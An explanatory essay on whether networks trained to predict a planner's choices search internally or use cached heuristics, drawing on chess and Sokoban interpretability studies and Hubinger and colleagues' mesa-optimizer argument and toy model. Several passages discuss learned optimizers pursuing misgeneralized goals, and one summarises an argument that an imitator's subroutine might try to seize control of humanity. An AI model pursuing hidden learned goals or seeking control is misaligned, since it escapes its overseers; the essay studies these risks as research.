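# Can a network predict a planner's choices from cached heuristics, without searching?

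## What it means to predict a planner with or without search

A planner is a system that chooses an action by generating possible futures, evaluating them and picking the best. Chess engines and many programs that steer robots are planners. Planning is slow because the number of possible futures multiplies with each step, so engineers often record a planner's choices in many situations and train a neural network to predict them. The network answers in one forward pass, a single run from input to output through a fixed number of layers, and has no search procedure programmed into it.

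Some students predict their teachers closely, even in chess, and researchers disagree about how they do it. Some think a network cannot predict the result of a search that well without doing some searching itself. Others think training stores patterns that link situations to good actions, and that these patterns are enough in situations like those in training. A third view is that networks look a few moves ahead in some positions and rely on patterns in the rest. The answer would help predict how a student will behave in situations its training never covered.

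### One board, solved three ways

In this tic-tac-toe position X is to move:

```
X O X
O O .
. X .
```

Three squares are free, so the game can continue in six ways, and a planner can play out all of them. If X takes the middle-right square, O's best reply is the bottom-right corner and the game ends in a draw. If X takes either bottom corner instead, O completes the middle row and wins. The planner therefore picks the middle-right square. This is an example of search, which means generating and comparing several candidate futures for the case at hand before choosing.

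Memorization, which means storing the answer to each particular case, gives the same move without looking ahead. The program finds the board in a table and copies the move stored beside it. Each of the nine squares is empty, X or O, so the table needs at most $3^9 = 19{,}683$ entries, though someone has to run the search once per entry to fill it in.

A short rule also predicts the move. The player completes their own line if they can, otherwise blocks the opponent's line, otherwise takes the centre, and otherwise takes a corner. X has no line to complete and O threatens the middle row, so X takes the middle-right square.

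Now suppose a student trains only on boards where exactly one move avoids defeat and that move is a block. Any new board from the same source is on-distribution, and on all such boards the short rule and the full search agree. The next board, with O to move, comes from elsewhere and is off-distribution:

```
X . .
. O .
. . X
```

Neither player threatens to win yet, so the rule's last clause applies and puts O in a corner. X takes the remaining corner, which blocks O's diagonal and threatens two lines at once, and O can stop only one. A planner that searches far enough finds this reply and plays a side square instead, which keeps the draw available.

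### Direct and amortized optimization

Search does its work after the board arrives. Write $x$ for the situation, $A(x)$ for the legal actions in it, and $Q(x,a)$ for the planner's estimate of how well action $a$ turns out. The planner's choice is

$$a^*(x)=\arg\max_{a\in A(x)} Q(x,a),$$

the action with the highest estimate. Computing a fresh argmax for every case is direct optimization. Most of the cost hides inside $Q$, because the planner has to expand future positions to estimate it. The standard example is Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible move sequences and spends most of its effort on the promising branches.

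Amortized optimization moves the work to an earlier date. It starts from a dataset $D$ of situations with their solutions and fits the parameters $\phi$ of some function $f_\phi$, once:

$$\hat\phi=\arg\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,a^*)\sim D}\big[L(a^*,f_\phi(x))\big],\qquad \hat a(x)=f_{\hat\phi}(x).$$

Here $L$ is a penalty for disagreement between the prediction and the recorded solution. Training adjusts $\phi$ to minimize the average penalty over the whole dataset, and it finishes before the new case arrives. The new case then requires only one evaluation of $f$, which can be much faster than solving it from scratch. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) gives the example of a network for modelling images that must solve 1,024 small optimization problems at a time. The amortized version takes 0.4 milliseconds, while solving the batch from scratch to the same quality takes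 about 8 seconds.

To amortize a cost is to spread it out. Amos traces the technical use of the word to variational inference, a statistical method that estimates an unknown probability distribution by solving an optimization problem. When every data point needs its own estimate, a statistician can run the optimization anew each time or train a network once to map data points to estimates. *Deep Amortized Inference for Probabilistic Programs* (2016) defines amortization broadly as using earlier inferences, or any precomputation, to make later inferences more efficient. *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) applies the same distinction to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. It classes most planners as "iterative", because they optimize anew for each state, and most policies learned without a model of the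 environment as amortized. Millidge later brought the distinction into debates about AI safety in the post *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, which replaces "iterative" with "direct" and makes claims about how the two kinds of system behave.

People use the word "amortized" inconsistently, as *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?* (2025) notes. That paper proposes a strict test, under which an amortized learner must handle any new case from its distribution with no further training and no additional approximation algorithm. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) uses the word more loosely, describing a language model's short correct answer as amortized inference, but acknowledges in a footnote that the technical meaning is narrower.

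When a student learns from a teacher's answers, "amortized" describes how the function $f_{\hat\phi}$ was obtained but leaves open what it computes. Training might produce an amortized heuristic, meaning a learned mapping from patterns in a situation to an action or a value, applied without searching. But the best available fit to a planner's answers might also be a small planner, and *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* raises this possibility.

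Many strong systems explicitly combine the two kinds of optimization. A policy network outputs a probability for each move, and these probabilities guide which moves the tree search explores first. A value network estimates how good a position is, so the search doesn't have to play every line to the end. This is added search, because an outside program calls the network many times. The dispute is only about internal search, which the network's own computation would carry out.

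### What the student gets to see

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a student on a teacher's outputs, which is called distillation. The teacher was Stockfish 16, a top chess engine that searches. It estimated a winning percentage for every legal move in every position from 10 million human games, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. The teacher's choice was the move with the highest percentage, as in the argmax formula.

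The students were three versions of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The first predicted the winning percentage of each legal move in a position and played the move with the highest predicted percentage. The second predicted the value of a position. To choose a move, it scored the position after each legal move and picked the one with the lowest predicted value for the opponent. The third used behavioral cloning, learning only from the moves the teacher chose. Its loss for a position $s$ was $-\log P_\theta(a^{*}(s)\mid s)$, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the teacher's move $a^{*}(s)$.

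None of these student networks is trained on the search itself. Stockfish examines many positions and rejects most of them, but the labels keep only the resulting percentages or the single best move. Predicting a planner's final choice is therefore a different task from imitating a written record of its search. A network trained on such records learns from the intermediate steps and can generate its own over many forward passes, each of which takes the earlier output as input. Success at this shows that the network can search by writing out steps, but it is poor evidence about what happens inside a single pass.

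Behavioral cloning throws away the most information. When several moves tied for best, Ruoss and colleagues arbitrarily chose one as the label, so a student that picks another equally good move is marked wrong. Playing the second-best move is also treated as just as wrong as giving away the queen. Amos describes this problem more generally, noting that a loss that measures distance from the recorded solution can treat two answers alike even when one is much worse by the planner's standard.

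Other student networks get a fuller training signal. Leela Chess Zero is an engine that combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. Its network learns to match the output of a whole tree search, though the tree itself is not part of the training target. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a version trained on data from an earlier model's searches.

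### Five ways to make the same choices

A system can match a planner's choices by at least five methods. The last column of the table shows the result of applying each method to the off-distribution board above, where X holds two opposite corners. A "move" is one player's turn.

| Method | What it does when a board arrives | On the opposite-corners board |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Finds the exact board and copies the stored move | Right if somebody stored this board; otherwise no answer |
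| Pattern-to-action rules | Checks for known patterns and outputs the attached action | A losing corner, with the short rule above |
| Learned value estimate, used greedily | Scores the position after each legal move and takes the best score | Right only if the scores already reflect the coming double threat |
| Look-ahead of fixed depth | Follows future moves for a set number of steps | At two moves every reply looks the same; at four the corners lose |
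| Open-ended search | Expands and compares continuations until the result is clear or time runs out | A side square |

The boundaries between these methods are blurry. A set of rules with enough exceptions becomes a table. A program that uses a value estimate greedily, by trying each legal move and scoring the result, does compare futures one move deep. Ruoss and colleagues still describe their student networks as performing no explicit search, which is reasonable if we remember that this comparison happens outside the network. The computation that makes the scores good has to happen inside each forward pass.

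Look-ahead also differs from search. Look-ahead means representing and using specific future moves, which a network could do along one line of play without comparing it with any other. Jenner and colleagues claim look-ahead for Leela's policy network but say they did not test whether it compares several lines, which is what they would call search. Open-ended search cannot fit in one forward pass because the number of layers is fixed. Any internal search is limited by how much information the network can store and how much sequential computation it can do.

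### Tests for internal search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A trained model that fits this description is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is Greek for "below", chosen as the opposite of "meta"). The definition depends on the algorithm inside the system, not on its behavior. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the optimizing was done by the person who designed it.

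This definition doesn't include a procedure for checking whether a network meets it. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) offers one. In that paper, a network plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and the plans influence its actions. Applied to internal search, this means that the network must represent candidate futures and evaluate them, and that its choice must causally depend on the evaluation.

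Researchers use probes to test whether a network represents future events. Probes are small classifiers trained to predict some fact from a network's internal activations. Bush and colleagues studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets in a grid. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the network would later push a box off it. A probe can sometimes work out the answer by itself, so they also trained probes on the raw board and measured how much more accurate the probes on the activations were.

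Evaluation is harder to identify. One sign is that a network changes its internal plan for a good reason, such as replacing a short route that turns out to be blocked with a longer one. Bush and colleagues call their evidence of evaluation qualitative and rely on interventions for more conclusive support.

In an intervention, researchers change something inside the network and check whether its choice changes. Jenner and colleagues used activation patching, in which they ran the network on a chess position, replaced the activations at one location in the network with those from a slightly altered position, and measured how far the probability of the right move fell. They picked alterations that strongly affected the network's preferred move but hardly affected a weaker network's output, since such a change should have little effect on a shallow heuristic. Intervening is necessary because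 a network might compute a future move but not use it to choose. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that this happens in a chess network, where learned priors override look-ahead.

Showing that a network compares several futures is probably the hardest part. The move a searcher plays doesn't reveal which lines it rejected, so a researcher has to guess those lines before looking for them. Jenner and colleagues faced a version of this problem and kept only puzzles that the network solved correctly. They write that if the network had been looking ahead along some other line, they could hardly have shown this without knowing which line.

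### Why matching outputs cannot identify the method

A network that agrees with a planner on every situation in a finite list could be using a table of the planner's answers, or any of the other four methods. Even testing every legal tic-tac-toe board would not distinguish a table from a search, because a complete table and a complete search compute the same function. A complete table for chess can be ruled out because it would be impossibly large, but the network's agreement with the planner adds no evidence against it.

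The same gap exists for goals. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained in mazes where every door is red. The agent earns the same reward whether its goal is to reach a door or to reach something red. We can tell which goal it has only by testing it in a maze with blue doors and other red objects.

Behavior that looks like planning can suggest that a network plans, but doesn't prove that it does. The Sokoban network solves more of the difficult levels when experimenters force it to stand still for a few steps before acting, as one would expect if it used the extra time to refine a plan. Bush and colleagues consider this only partial evidence because complex learned heuristics might produce the same effect, so they looked inside the network.

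Outputs are evidence of which method a student uses when the test cases are ones where the methods give different answers. A student that plays a side square on the opposite-corners board is not using the short rule, but it may be using a longer rule with an extra clause for opposite corners.

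## The argument that predicting a planner requires search inside the network

We can't tell from a student's outputs how it produces them, so people who expect internal search argue from the training process instead. They claim that training on enough different situations will tend to produce a network that searches, because searching is the most efficient way to get the answers right. Hubinger and colleagues argued this in detail in 2019, as part of explaining when they would expect a mesa-optimizer to appear.

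They noted that the best algorithms for chess, Go and shogi ran a hand-written tree search guided by learned heuristics, and suggested that arguably nothing else would be adequate. Their boldest claim was that if somebody did train a plain deep Q-network to play chess well, it would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search internally. A deep Q-network learns from rewards to estimate $Q(x,a)$ for each action and has no search programmed into it. A footnote limits the claim to reasonable computational constraints, presumably to exclude a network so large that it could store an answer for every position. The students that Ruoss and colleagues trained five years later test the claim fairly directly.

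Hubinger and colleagues use TreeQN, an agent with a tree search built into its network, to show what such a network might contain. TreeQN predicts future states in its own internal representation and searches over them while computing its value estimates. They suggest that a plain network with enough capacity could learn a similar algorithm without anyone designing it in.

### Who does the optimizing

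The argument relies on measuring optimization in bits. A policy is a complete rule for choosing actions, and finding a good one means ruling out others. Each halving of the set of remaining policies counts as one bit, so 10 bits narrow 1,024 policies down to one. Hubinger and colleagues hypothesize that any given level of reliable performance requires some minimum number of bits. Training can supply these bits by tuning the network, or the network can supply them by optimizing after it receives a case.

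Training has a harder task than search because it has to produce heuristics that work in any case, while a search only has to find the best action for one. The short tic-tac-toe rule loses on the opposite-corners board because it came from other kinds of boards, whereas a search starts from the pieces on the current board. In a game that branches as much as chess, most positions are new, and Hubinger and colleagues think this is why search does so well there. They accept that heuristics are often the better choice, especially when developers use far more computation to train a network than to run it.

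The paper also offers evolution as an analogy, though only as an illustration. Plants follow simple policies that evolution had to tune directly across a huge range of circumstances. Animals with nervous systems can work out what to do from what they currently perceive, and humans cope even with environments that none of their ancestors met.

### A toy model of the trade-off

Hubinger and colleagues put the argument into a small model. Suppose an environment consists of $N$ different cases, each of which needs a completely distinct policy. The other symbols are:

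- $P$, the total optimization power of the training process in bits, which is roughly proportional to the number of training steps
- $x$, the optimization in bits that the network itself performs on each case at run time
- $f(x)$, the part of $P$ that training must spend to produce a network capable of $x$ bits of optimization

Training spends the remaining $P-f(x)$ bits on tuning the network's behavior directly. That tuning has to cover all $N$ cases, so each case receives $\frac{P-f(x)}{N}$. The network's own optimization goes entirely to the case at hand, which receives all $x$ bits. If training settles on the value of $x$ that gives each case the most optimization in total, then

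$$x^*=\arg\max_x\ \frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x,\qquad\text{where } P-f(x)\ge 0.$$

The paper contains no numbers, so these are only illustrative. Let $P$ be 100,000 bits and let $f(x)=1{,}000x$, which means that every bit of run-time search requires 1,000 bits of training. The network can then search with at most 100 bits, which requires all 100,000 bits of training.

| Number of cases $N$ | Bits per case from caching alone ($x=0$) | Bits per case from full run-time search ($x=100$) |
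|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 100 |

With 100 cases, caching gives ten times as much optimization per case as searching, but with 10,000 cases, searching gives ten times as much as caching. The total per case is $\frac{100{,}000}{N}+x\left(1-\frac{1{,}000}{N}\right)$, so more search (a larger $x$) lowers the total when $N$ is below 1,000 and raises it when $N$ is above 1,000. As cases are added, each one gets less of the cached tuning, while run-time search remains just as useful.

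The all-or-nothing result depends on the assumption that the training needed for search grows in a straight line. If each further bit of search is instead harder to learn than the last, with $f(x)=10x^2$, the best $x$ is the point where the next bit of search takes $N$ bits of training, which is $x=N/20$, up to the same limit of 100. At $N=1{,}000$, the best network uses 50 bits of search. Learning them takes 25,000 bits of training and leaves 75 bits of tuning per case, for a total of 125. Pure caching and pure search each give 100. So under the model's other assumptions, the best network can be one that does some searching and relies on heuristics for the rest. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions.

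### Search as a short description of a policy

Hubinger and colleagues also argue that training methods tend to favor simple solutions, and that a procedure for finding good actions can be much shorter than a list of them. Their example is a maze. If the route follows no pattern, a list of 10,000 left-or-right turns takes 10,000 bits, while a general maze-solving program might fit in 500 bytes, or 4,000 bits (the number of turns and the program size are made up). A training process that strongly favors short descriptions could therefore produce a program that solves every maze, even if the training data included only one.

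The pressure to compress can come from several sources. A network of limited size has to use its parameters efficiently. Engineers often add a penalty on large parameters, and neural networks seem to favor simple functions even without one. Compression helps only when the data contains patterns, so a classifier trained on random noise would gain nothing from it.

A planner looks like the best possible case for this argument because its choices are known to have a short description, whereas for most data nobody knows whether one exists. The choices come from a program that is tiny compared with a list of its answers to millions of positions. That program completely describes the training data, and the open question is whether a network can learn it and has time to execute it.

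johnswentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, took the compression argument further. He thinks many people dismiss learned search because they picture a program that generates complete plans and throws away the bad ones, which is hopelessly slow. Good search algorithms work differently. A program looking for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle solves smaller problems, such as getting to Sacramento or San Francisco, and uses a rough estimate of the remaining distance to decide which to work on. The estimate comes from an easier version of the problem. In a maze, for instance, the program can ignore the walls and measure the straight line to the exit. This trick, called relaxation, produces heuristics for many kinds of problem, so a general search method doesn't need a separate stock of heuristics for every goal.

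The same procedure that finds a route to Seattle will find one to Sacramento if it receives a different destination. johnswentworth calls such a procedure retargetable, and defines general-purpose search as a process that takes any goal from a broad class and returns a plan that achieves it. He expects training to find such processes because it favors policies that need few parameters. Such a policy leaves the other parameters free to vary, so a larger share of all possible parameter settings implements it, and training is more likely to land on one of them. If the tasks are varied, a few general parts that the network can reuse will need fewer parameters than many specialized ones.

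In the comments, Ivan Vendrov rejected the premise about compression. He argued that standard training favors parameters that are small in magnitude, which isn't the same as favoring short programs. If large networks contained short programs, he reasoned, engineers should be able to distill GPT-3, a language model from 2020, into a network 10 to 100 times smaller. He wrote in 2022 that in practice performance dropped sharply once networks were shrunk to about half their size. Lucius Bushnaq replied that there were hints from unpublished mathematics that small parameters and short descriptions might be nearly equivalent. He added that the free directions in a network's parameter space need not line up with individual parameters that an engineer could delete. Neither settled the point. Vendrov also thought that the benefit of reuse applies only to recurrent networks, which run the same layers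 repeatedly. This makes sense, since each layer of a standard transformer has its own parameters, so a routine needed at two depths has to be stored twice. Vendrov nevertheless said that the post had made him substantially more inclined to expect learned search.

Retargetability is less useful than johnswentworth suggests for a student network that predicts a single planner, because the planner always has the same goal. It might still help with subgoals, such as winning the queen.

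His definition is also broader than "generating and comparing several candidate futures". Another commenter, Oliver Sourbut, noted that it seems to cover the standard matrix formula for fitting a line to data, which gives the best answer without comparing alternatives. The post *Searching for Search* argues more generally that researchers don't really know what "search" is, and that possible search algorithms are far more varied than the usual examples. A broader definition makes the claim that a network must search easier to defend, but a network that meets that definition may contain nothing like a planner's tree.

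### Predicting someone who reasons

The last of the three arguments starts with people, who often choose by considering options and picking one, so a network that predicts them has to deal with optimization in some form. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a system able to reason about optimization could probably use the same machinery to optimize. They also raise the possibility that predicting human behavior requires running a process similar to human judgment, including motives for preferring one decision to another. If this holds for people, it should hold at least as well for a planner, which only optimizes.

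Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, examine a version of this argument that they call the Rational Subroutine Argument. It claims that if an imitator can simulate humans reasoning from ends to means, then that ability exists somewhere inside it, and it concludes that the subroutine with this ability will try to take control of humanity. Cohen and Hutter reject this conclusion because a subroutine that works out a plan in order to predict a person doesn't thereby carry out the plan. They object much less to the opening claim. They allow that a predictor might need to simulate human reasoning, which is fairly good and a bit lazy, but ask why it would ever need to simulate perfectly optimized reasoning.

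Their paper also reconstructs an older argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, that very accurate prediction sometimes requires deciding what to pay attention to and what to think about next. Those decisions must serve the goal of accurate prediction. A network that made them would be searching over its own computations instead of chess moves. Cohen and Hutter again direct their objections at the later, more alarming steps of the argument.

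The weak point in the opening claim is the word "simulate". A network that simulates a planner certainly contains planning, but the dispute is over whether a network must simulate a planner to predict it. A network could predict castling without simulating the planner if it recognized the kind of position in which the planner usually castles.

### When predicting is harder than producing

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting text can take more ability than writing it. GPTs are language models trained to predict the next token, roughly the next word. Suppose someone multiplies two prime numbers and puts the product on a web page, followed by the primes: "8633, 89, 97". A predictor that has seen only 8633 has to factor it to know what comes next. Primes with hundreds of digits are still easy to multiply, but nobody knows a practical way to factor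 their product on an ordinary computer. Yudkowsky's other example is a page that lists hashes, each followed by the text it came from. A hash is a scrambled code that is easy to compute from a text and, by design, very hard to reverse.

He is answering people who think a model trained on human writing can never become more capable than the humans who wrote it. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, which is more recent, makes the same reply. The argument works against that view because a perfect predictor of the internet would need abilities that no writer has.

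The argument transfers only partly to planners. The prime numbers are hard to predict because the page gives their product before the primes themselves. Tom Shlomi, commenting on Yudkowsky's post, pointed out that when data come in the order in which a process generated them, a predictor cannot do better than the process itself. A record of a planner's choices has that order, with each position before the move chosen, so rerunning the planner will normally give the move.

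Two of Yudkowsky's other examples fit planners better. In one, people may spend hours writing a text, but a model predicting it gets only as many serial steps per token as it has layers. Similarly, a network trained on a chess engine's outputs gets only one forward pass to predict the result of a long search.

The other example is that a model trained on human writing is rewarded for predicting human errors, which takes more than making errors itself. Planners also make errors. For example, a chess planner that looks exactly four moves ahead will fall into traps that close on the fifth, and a student with perfect knowledge of chess would predict the wrong move in those positions. Jan Kulveit, who criticized much of the post, remarked that the simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to emulate the process that caused it. For this planner, that would mean looking four moves ahead,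 which is probably the best reason to expect that predicting a planner closely requires search. Kulveit also argued that predicting random errors would usually waste a limited system's resources.

### What the loss rewards and what a network learns

The prime number example also shows where the argument can go wrong. A network that factors large numbers gets a lower training loss, but no language model learns to factor enormous ones, as Yudkowsky accepts. So a network may not acquire an ability that the loss rewards, and even if it does, it may not use a particular mechanism such as search.

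The loss in behavioral cloning depends only on the probability the student assigns to the teacher's move, so a table, a set of pattern rules and a tree search all get the same loss if they assign that move the same probability. Training can favor one of them only indirectly, because it is easier to find, uses fewer parameters or predicts the teacher's moves better in other positions.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, agreed in a comment on Yudkowsky's post that GPTs are best seen as predictors and could in the limit become much more capable than humans. But he wrote that the loss function alone doesn't determine where a model's most useful thinking comes from. The model might develop its own methods because they help it predict people, or it might reach good answers by predicting, and so reproducing, the steps a person would take. He proposed asking the model to predict how a news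 story turns out, and then asking it to predict a human reasoning step by step about how the story will turn out. If the second answer is better, part of the model's ability comes from copying useful steps that humans wrote down. He thought that models would become transformative well before the limit, so experiments would be needed to find out which kind of thinking matters most.

A student that sees only a planner's final moves has no written steps to copy, so any search it performs must have developed because it helped predict those moves. The argument for internal search therefore depends on the harder of Christiano's two routes.

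Christiano also objected to reasoning from the difficulty of perfect prediction. If you saw your opponent's rock-paper-scissors move in advance, but encrypted with RSA, a standard method that nobody can practically break, you would have to break the encryption to play perfectly. That makes the game in one sense harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But a policy can win a third of its games without breaking the encryption, because random guessing wins that often. By the same reasoning, a high score at predicting chess moves is evidence of search only if it exceeds what a network can reach without searching.

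Later readers of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* divided along similar lines. One reviewer complained that the post shows that GPTs have a prediction task, while its title and last line make a claim about what GPTs are. Another reader defended the post as claiming only that the loss keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level. Read this way, the post is right, but it doesn't support any particular view of how GPTs make their predictions.

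Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues at greater length that we can't infer what kind of computation a model performs from the fact that it was trained on prediction. Evolution selected humans for reproducing, but a person solving an equation is doing mathematics and may have no thought of reproduction. The essay's example comes from researchers at Anthropic, who studied how the company's model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Claude has to track how many characters the line already contains. A separate internal feature for each of 100 possible counts would be inefficient, and a single number would be too imprecise. By the essay's own rough account, Claude represents the count as a position on a spiral-like curve in six dimensions and compares counts by rotating the curve.

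Training produced this compact algorithm because it helps with prediction, as the compression argument would lead one to expect. But the pressure for economy led to a clever way of storing and comparing two quantities, not to a search, and nobody could have inferred that mechanism from the loss function.

### What the argument has to assume

Even if search would predict a planner well, a network will learn to search only if training can reach a network that does. Gradient descent, the usual training method, improves a network in small steps. Hubinger and colleagues worry that half of a search algorithm may be useless, in which case training would not favor building the first half. They expect search to be easier to reach in larger networks and in networks that can store intermediate results and return to them.

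Training must also favor short descriptions more strongly than short running times. Hubinger and colleagues think that a penalty on running time would favor heuristics worked out in advance, and they conjecture that the smallest or shallowest circuit of logic gates that solves a problem can never be a mesa-optimizer. A forward pass sets a hard limit on running time, which limits $x$ in the toy model. With 10,000 cases and the original costs, a network that could perform only 5 bits of search would still benefit slightly from searching, reaching 14.5 bits per case, compared with 10 from caching alone and 100 from the full search.

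The model further assumes that $f(x)$ doesn't depend on $N$, so that learning to search is equally hard in varied and uniform environments. The justification is that optimization is much the same procedure everywhere. Hubinger and colleagues admit that this is only approximately true, and it may be less true of chess, where a search works well only if it accurately evaluates the positions it reaches.

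The argument, however, depends mostly on the assumption that every case needs a completely distinct policy. Training has to divide its effort by $N$ only if nothing learned about one case helps with another. Hubinger and colleagues concede that $N$ is vague, since two environments can differ at various levels of detail. Real chess positions do share structure. For example, it is useful to notice a knight that attacks the king and queen at once in millions of positions.

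Sharing even a small part of the tuning across cases can reverse this result. Suppose that 1 percent of the training effort produces tuning that helps in every case, and the rest is divided among the cases as before. With 10,000 cases, caching now gives each case 1,000 bits from the shared part and 9.9 from the rest, about ten times what full search provides. With these made-up numbers, caching does at least as well as search for any number of cases once the shared part reaches a tenth of a percent.

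Someone who expects internal search can reply that general patterns don't determine the best move in every position. A network may learn every general pattern in chess and still miss a move that works only because a particular pawn is on a particular square. How well cached heuristics can predict a planner then depends on how often such details determine its choice.

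## The reply that cached heuristics are enough

People who doubt that a network has to search point out that training measures its average agreement with the planner on the training distribution. The planner has already searched to produce each training example, and any network that reproduces its choices often enough gets a low loss. If recurring patterns predict most of those choices, a network can store the patterns instead of searching.

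Write $h(x)$ for the move the student picks in situation $x$, and $D$ for the distribution of training situations. The reply needs only

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[h(x)\neq a^*(x)\big]\le\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is whatever error rate still counts as a close match. Situations outside $D$ don't enter into this condition, and rare ones inside it hardly matter. Suppose that stored patterns settle the planner's choice in 97 of every 100 positions and the other 3 require calculation (the figures are invented). A student that gets all 3 wrong still agrees with the planner 97 percent of the time. If $\varepsilon$ is 5 percent, it has no need to search. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 percent, it has to get at least two of those three right in some other way, so the reply becomes harder to defend as the match gets closer.

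### A weak form and a strong form

The weak form of the reply is that search isn't necessary. Some mapping that doesn't search meets the condition, fits into a network of realistic size, and can be learned through training. Without the size limit, this would be trivial, because a big enough lookup table would always meet the condition. The strong form is that the networks people actually train to predict planners don't search.

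Someone can accept the weak form and reject the strong one. Gradient descent might find search even if search is unnecessary, for instance because it takes fewer parameters. Hubinger and colleagues deny the weak form for chess when they guess that a plain deep Q-network would have to learn something like a tree search to play well. Their compression argument counts only against the strong form, because it concerns what training tends to produce.

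The two forms also need different evidence. A single network that predicts a planner closely and demonstrably doesn't search would establish the weak form for that planner and error rate. The strong form concerns the internal workings of many networks, and if it means "never", one network with internal search would refute it. Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead in Leela's policy network, which already makes "never" seem a risky claim, although following one line of play falls short of search.

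### How searches turn into stored patterns

On the tic-tac-toe board where X had three free squares and had to block the middle row, the planner played out six continuations and recorded "middle-right". If it does this for thousands of boards, certain patterns will repeatedly appear with the same move. For example, when O has two marks in the middle row and the right-hand square is empty, the recorded move is almost always middle-right, unless X can win at once.

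Gradient descent picks up such regularities. The simplest student that can learn them gives each move a score by adding up weights for the patterns on the board, and then converts the scores into probabilities. Let $\phi_j(x)$ be 1 if pattern $j$ is present and 0 if not, and let $w_{aj}$ be the weight that links pattern $j$ to move $a$. Then

$$s_a(x)=\sum_j w_{aj}\,\phi_j(x),\qquad P(a\mid x)=\frac{e^{s_a(x)}}{\sum_b e^{s_b(x)}}.$$

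With the behavioral cloning loss, one training step on a board changes each weight by

$$\Delta w_{aj}=\eta\,\big(\mathbf{1}[a=a^*(x)]-P(a\mid x)\big)\,\phi_j(x),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\mathbf{1}[a=a^*(x)]$ is 1 for the planner's move and 0 for every other move. If all weights start at zero, the student gives each of the three free squares a probability of one third. With a step size of 0.3, the weight linking "O threatens the middle row" to the middle-right square rises by $0.3\times\frac{2}{3}=0.2$, and its weights for the two corners fall by 0.1 each. If this were the only pattern, the student would now give the block a probability of about 40 percent.

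The pattern "X holds the top-left corner" is also on the board, so its weight changes by the same amount. But on other boards with X in that corner, the planner plays elsewhere, and the changes to that weight largely cancel. The changes to the threatened row's weight keep going in the same direction. A deep network also has to learn which patterns to detect. It does so by the same process, as the error signal passes back through the layers and strengthens internal features that would have improved the prediction.

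The planner needed the six continuations to find the right move, but they never enter the student's update, which only slightly strengthens a link between a pattern and a move. Chess players know many links of this kind. For example, sacrificing a bishop on the pawn beside the castled king tends to work when a knight and the queen are ready to join the attack. An engine may examine millions of positions to establish that the sacrifice works in a particular game. A student that has seen enough of these games can suggest it from the arrangement of the pieces, but it will sometimes be wrong, because a single defender on the right square can make the sacrifice fail.

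### Counting patterns instead of cases

The toy model from Hubinger and colleagues favors search in varied environments because each of its $N$ cases needs a distinct policy. An extension that they don't consider is to count patterns instead. Suppose the $N$ cases fall under $K$ shared patterns, and tuning the response to a pattern helps in every case that falls under it. Training then divides its effort by $K$:

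$$x^*=\arg\max_x\ \frac{P-f(x)}{K}+x.$$

In the earlier made-up example, training supplies 100,000 bits, and each bit of run-time search uses 1,000 of them. If 10,000 cases each need their own policy, caching gives 10 bits per case and full search gives 100. If those cases share 100 patterns, caching gives 1,000 bits per case and full search still gives 100. With these numbers, caching gives more bits per case than full search whenever there are fewer than 1,000 patterns, however many cases there are.

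The extension assumes that recognizing a pattern requires no resources and, more importantly, that the pattern settles the choice. If patterns can instead contribute at most 60 bits to any case, because the rest depends on details such as which square one pawn is on, then caching alone provides at most 60 bits, which is worse than the 100 from full search. The best network uses 6,000 bits of training for all the caching that helps and the other 94,000 for learning to search, for a total of 154 bits per case. The argument then no longer depends on the number of cases. It depends on how many patterns a planner's choices follow and how far those patterns determine the choice, and the toy model can't supply either number.

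### The pressure to answer quickly

Hubinger and colleagues themselves make some of the best arguments for this reply. They accept that heavy training and a penalty on running time both favor heuristics, and they name tic-tac-toe as a task where a mesa-optimizer would have no advantage, because simple rules can play it perfectly. They also suggest that restricting a system to narrow tasks would make mesa-optimizers less likely, and predicting one planner in one game is a very narrow task.

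A student that answers in one forward pass is under a time penalty even if nobody adds one, because it has to finish all its computation before it gives an output. The pressure toward heuristics that Hubinger and colleagues describe therefore applies directly to students.

Millidge reaches a similar view in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. Tree search requires repeated steps and branching, but the forward pass of current networks has a fixed length and no built-in support for either. He therefore thinks powerful mesa-optimizers would be hard to implement inside a single pass, though he says he is fairly uncertain. He mentions as a possible exception that language models can learn to solve linear regression problems presented in their input, perhaps by running something like gradient descent internally.

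Millidge expects advanced AI in general to be a hybrid that is mostly amortized, because amortization saves so much computation and because people seem to work this way. People act from habit when a task is familiar or they are under mental load, and they plan when a task is new and they have energy to spare. This prediction is about whole systems, which may contain an explicit planner, so it supports the strong form only as a tendency.

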